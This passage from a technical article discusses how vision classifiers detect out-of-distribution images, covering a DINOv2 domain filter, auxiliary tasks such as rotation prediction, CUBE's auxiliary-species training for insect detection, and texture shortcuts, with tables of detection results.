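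Some of the benefit may have little to do with language. In a set of face photographs where hair colour was a shortcut for gender, explicit guidance raised accuracy from 61.3% to 72.1%. When the researchers gave the language model random weights, so that its output no longer carried the meaning of the descriptions, accuracy was still 67.3%. More than half of the improvement therefore didn't depend on what the language model had learned. But on CIFAR-10, random weights reduced accuracy below that of the ordinary network.

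### Filtering by domain

Training is not the only way to supply richer features. A detector can also take them from a second network. Yang and colleagues, who proved that a classifier trained on a single domain can lose the features that identify the domain, proposed a filter with two stages:

1. Run the training pictures through the pretrained DINOv2 network without adjusting its weights. Measure how far each picture's features are from those of its neighbours, and set a threshold that 99% of the training pictures meet.
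2. Measure the same distance for a new picture. If it exceeds the threshold, flag the picture as coming from another domain.
3. Otherwise, pass the picture to an ordinary detector, which uses the representation of the network trained for the task.

The first two steps form the filter, and the last is the second stage. The researchers tested the method by withholding a third of the classes in each collection. The table gives the average FPR@95 over ten collections, with a ResNet-50 as the task-trained network.

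| Detector | Pictures from other domains | Novel classes from the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained features alone | 0.9% | 79.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 25.8% | 64.4% |
| Nearest neighbours, with the filter | 2.5% | 64.3% |
| Mahalanobis score | 16.2% | 59.9% |
| Mahalanobis score, with the filter | 11.8% | 60.0% |

With the nearest-neighbour detector, the filter nearly solved the problem of detecting pictures from other domains, but it made no difference to detecting novel classes from the same domain. A rabbit and a cat photographed in the same garden share a domain, so the filter would pass the rabbit on to the second-stage detector, which would be no better than before at recognising it as new.

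Pretrained features alone did especially badly on butterflies. Their AUROC for detecting new species was 0.530, close to chance, while the Mahalanobis score on the task-trained ResNet-50 reached 0.868. Training that network to classify butterflies apparently produced features that also separate new species from known ones. The pretrained features may also have contained some useful information that irrelevant features obscured.

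The filter also needs a training set with few outliers. One collection of rock photographs, which is excluded from the averages, had outliers that included a marble countertop. These outliers raised the threshold so much that the filtered nearest-neighbour detector accepted 52.5% of pictures from other domains. Lowering the threshold so that 98% of training pictures met it reduced this to 27.9%, but the detector then rejected more pictures of known classes.

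### Are extra training tasks insufficient?

Yang and colleagues argued that extra tasks such as rotation can't reliably prevent the loss of features. A task that teaches useful features in one domain may be useless in another, and if the extra task conflicts with classification, training usually favors classification.

Supervised contrastive learning trains a network to pull together the representations of pictures with the same label and push apart those of pictures with different labels. A ResNet-50 trained this way and used with a nearest-neighbour detector accepted 32.9% of pictures from other domains.

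That is weak evidence against rotation prediction, because supervised contrastive learning relies on the same class labels as ordinary training and so gives the network little reason to keep information that the labels don't require. Predicting rotation requires such information. The collapse theorem allows for this, because the "label" in it can stand for any task. If a network has to predict both the class and the rotation angle, even the most compressed representation must contain enough information to predict both.

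Yang and colleagues based their case on pictures from other domains, while Ahmed and Courville tested new classes from the same collection. The contrastive network did slightly better on new classes from the same domain than the ordinary ResNet-50 with the same detector, accepting 61.5% of these images instead of 64.4%. The comparison isn't exact, since the ordinary network started from ImageNet weights and the contrastive one from scratch.

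The point about different domains is stronger, because tissue slides and satellite pictures have no right way up, so a network can learn little from predicting their rotation. The results for hounds suggest that even within a single domain, an extra task helps only if it requires features that separate the new class from the known ones.

### Learning from other species

Researchers can train the network on examples of what it should reject, rather than choosing a task and hoping the network learns the right features from it. CUBE, the insect detector from Tan and colleagues, uses auxiliary species as these examples.

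Earlier methods often treated all auxiliary species as one large "unknown" class. CUBE instead links each auxiliary picture to the few known species it most resembles, and training lowers the probabilities that the classifier gives to those species. Each known species also gets a second score, called an exit logit, for insects that resemble it but belong to another species. If the ordinary logit for a species is z and its exit logit is e, the local probability that the insect is unknown is

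exp(e) / (exp(z) + exp(e))

With z = 4 and e = 1, this is 0.05. If the exit logit rises to 5, the value becomes 0.73, even though the insect matches the known species as well as before. CUBE also stores the average features of each auxiliary species, and rates an insect as more likely to be unfamiliar if its features are closer to one of these averages than to the known species CUBE predicts.

The paper's headline result, a mean AUROC of 98.4% on Open-Insect's Central American data, comes from CUBE-E, a version that also uses the location of each photograph. The table lists the contributions separately.

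| Version | Unknown local species | Unknown species from elsewhere | Non-moths | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known species only | 0.929 | 0.947 | 0.967 | 0.948 |
| With basic auxiliary training | 0.949 | 0.979 | 0.981 | 0.970 |
| CUBE | 0.958 | 0.987 | 0.991 | 0.979 |
| CUBE-E, with location | 0.960 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.984 |

Simply including auxiliary species in training produced the largest improvement. Adding location data helped most with species from elsewhere, because location is a strong clue for them regardless of the insect's appearance, but it hardly helped with local species. In the separate test from Barro Colorado Island, location data lowered average precision from 38.8% to 36.0%.

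Auxiliary species can correct a texture shortcut directly. In the example with cats and cars, adding fur coats labelled "not a cat" forced the classifier to give more weight to shape. An auxiliary moth with a known moth's wing pattern but a different wing shape would have the same effect. A moth that differed in both pattern and shape would not help, because the classifier could reject it by its pattern alone.

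### Species unlike the auxiliary ones

A new species may differ from the known ones in a way that no auxiliary species does. In Deecke and colleagues' robot-arm test, for example, auxiliary objects in several colours made it easy to detect blue cones but not red cubes.

Non-moths provide a partial test for insects, because they are the least like the known species. Basic auxiliary training raised their AUROC from 0.967 to 0.981, but they were already easy to detect. Some of CUBE's later improvement on them came from a separate model trained on many kinds of organisms, which may have included some of the "unknown" insects.

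A new moth is harder to detect when it closely resembles a known species but none of the auxiliary ones. Tan and colleagues did not report results by similarity to the nearest auxiliary species. In *Open-Insect*, Chen, Lang and colleagues (2025) sorted unknown insects by their relationship to the known species, from members of the same genus to insects of a different order. Sorting them by their relationship to the nearest auxiliary species would show how quickly the benefit fades as that relationship becomes more distant.

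Auxiliary training may also be unnecessary in some places. Chen and colleagues compared 38 methods and found that simple scores computed from an already trained classifier were still a strong baseline. They also showed that auxiliary data can help in regions with few labelled pictures.

### Better detection with the texture cue intact

A successful remedy shows that the original detector's misses were avoidable. Adding the rotation task made held-out cats much easier to detect without any new photographs of objects, so the existing photographs must already have contained useful information that the network didn't learn to use in ordinary training. This improvement doesn't prove that the network now relies less on texture.

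Suppose a remedy raises shape's contribution to a cat's logit from 0.5 to 2.5 and leaves fur's at 4.5. An ordinary cat now has a logit of 7. The animal with a cat's fur and a car's shape has a logit of 2, and its probability of being a cat falls from 0.982 to 0.881. A detector that flags probabilities below 0.95 now catches it. But the classifier responds to fur as strongly as before and still labels the animal a cat. A test with conflicting cues would count that answer as a texture choice.

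A failed remedy is just as hard to interpret. The rotation task helped little with hounds, perhaps because texture wasn't the problem, or because the classifier didn't learn from it the features that distinguish one hound from another.

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to measure texture use and the detection of new classes in the same networks. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* comes closest. It tests for texture and other shortcuts, and it also reports scores on ImageNet-O, a collection of objects outside the ImageNet classes. Explicit guidance raised the score from 41.7 to 46.7, but implicit guidance raised it only to 42.2, a change smaller than the variation between runs. Explicit guidance therefore did more for unfamiliar objects, even though implicit guidance had done more to reduce reliance on shortcuts in the tests on faces and on waterbirds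 against land. The paper doesn't state what the ImageNet-O scores measure, so the size of the gain is uncertain.
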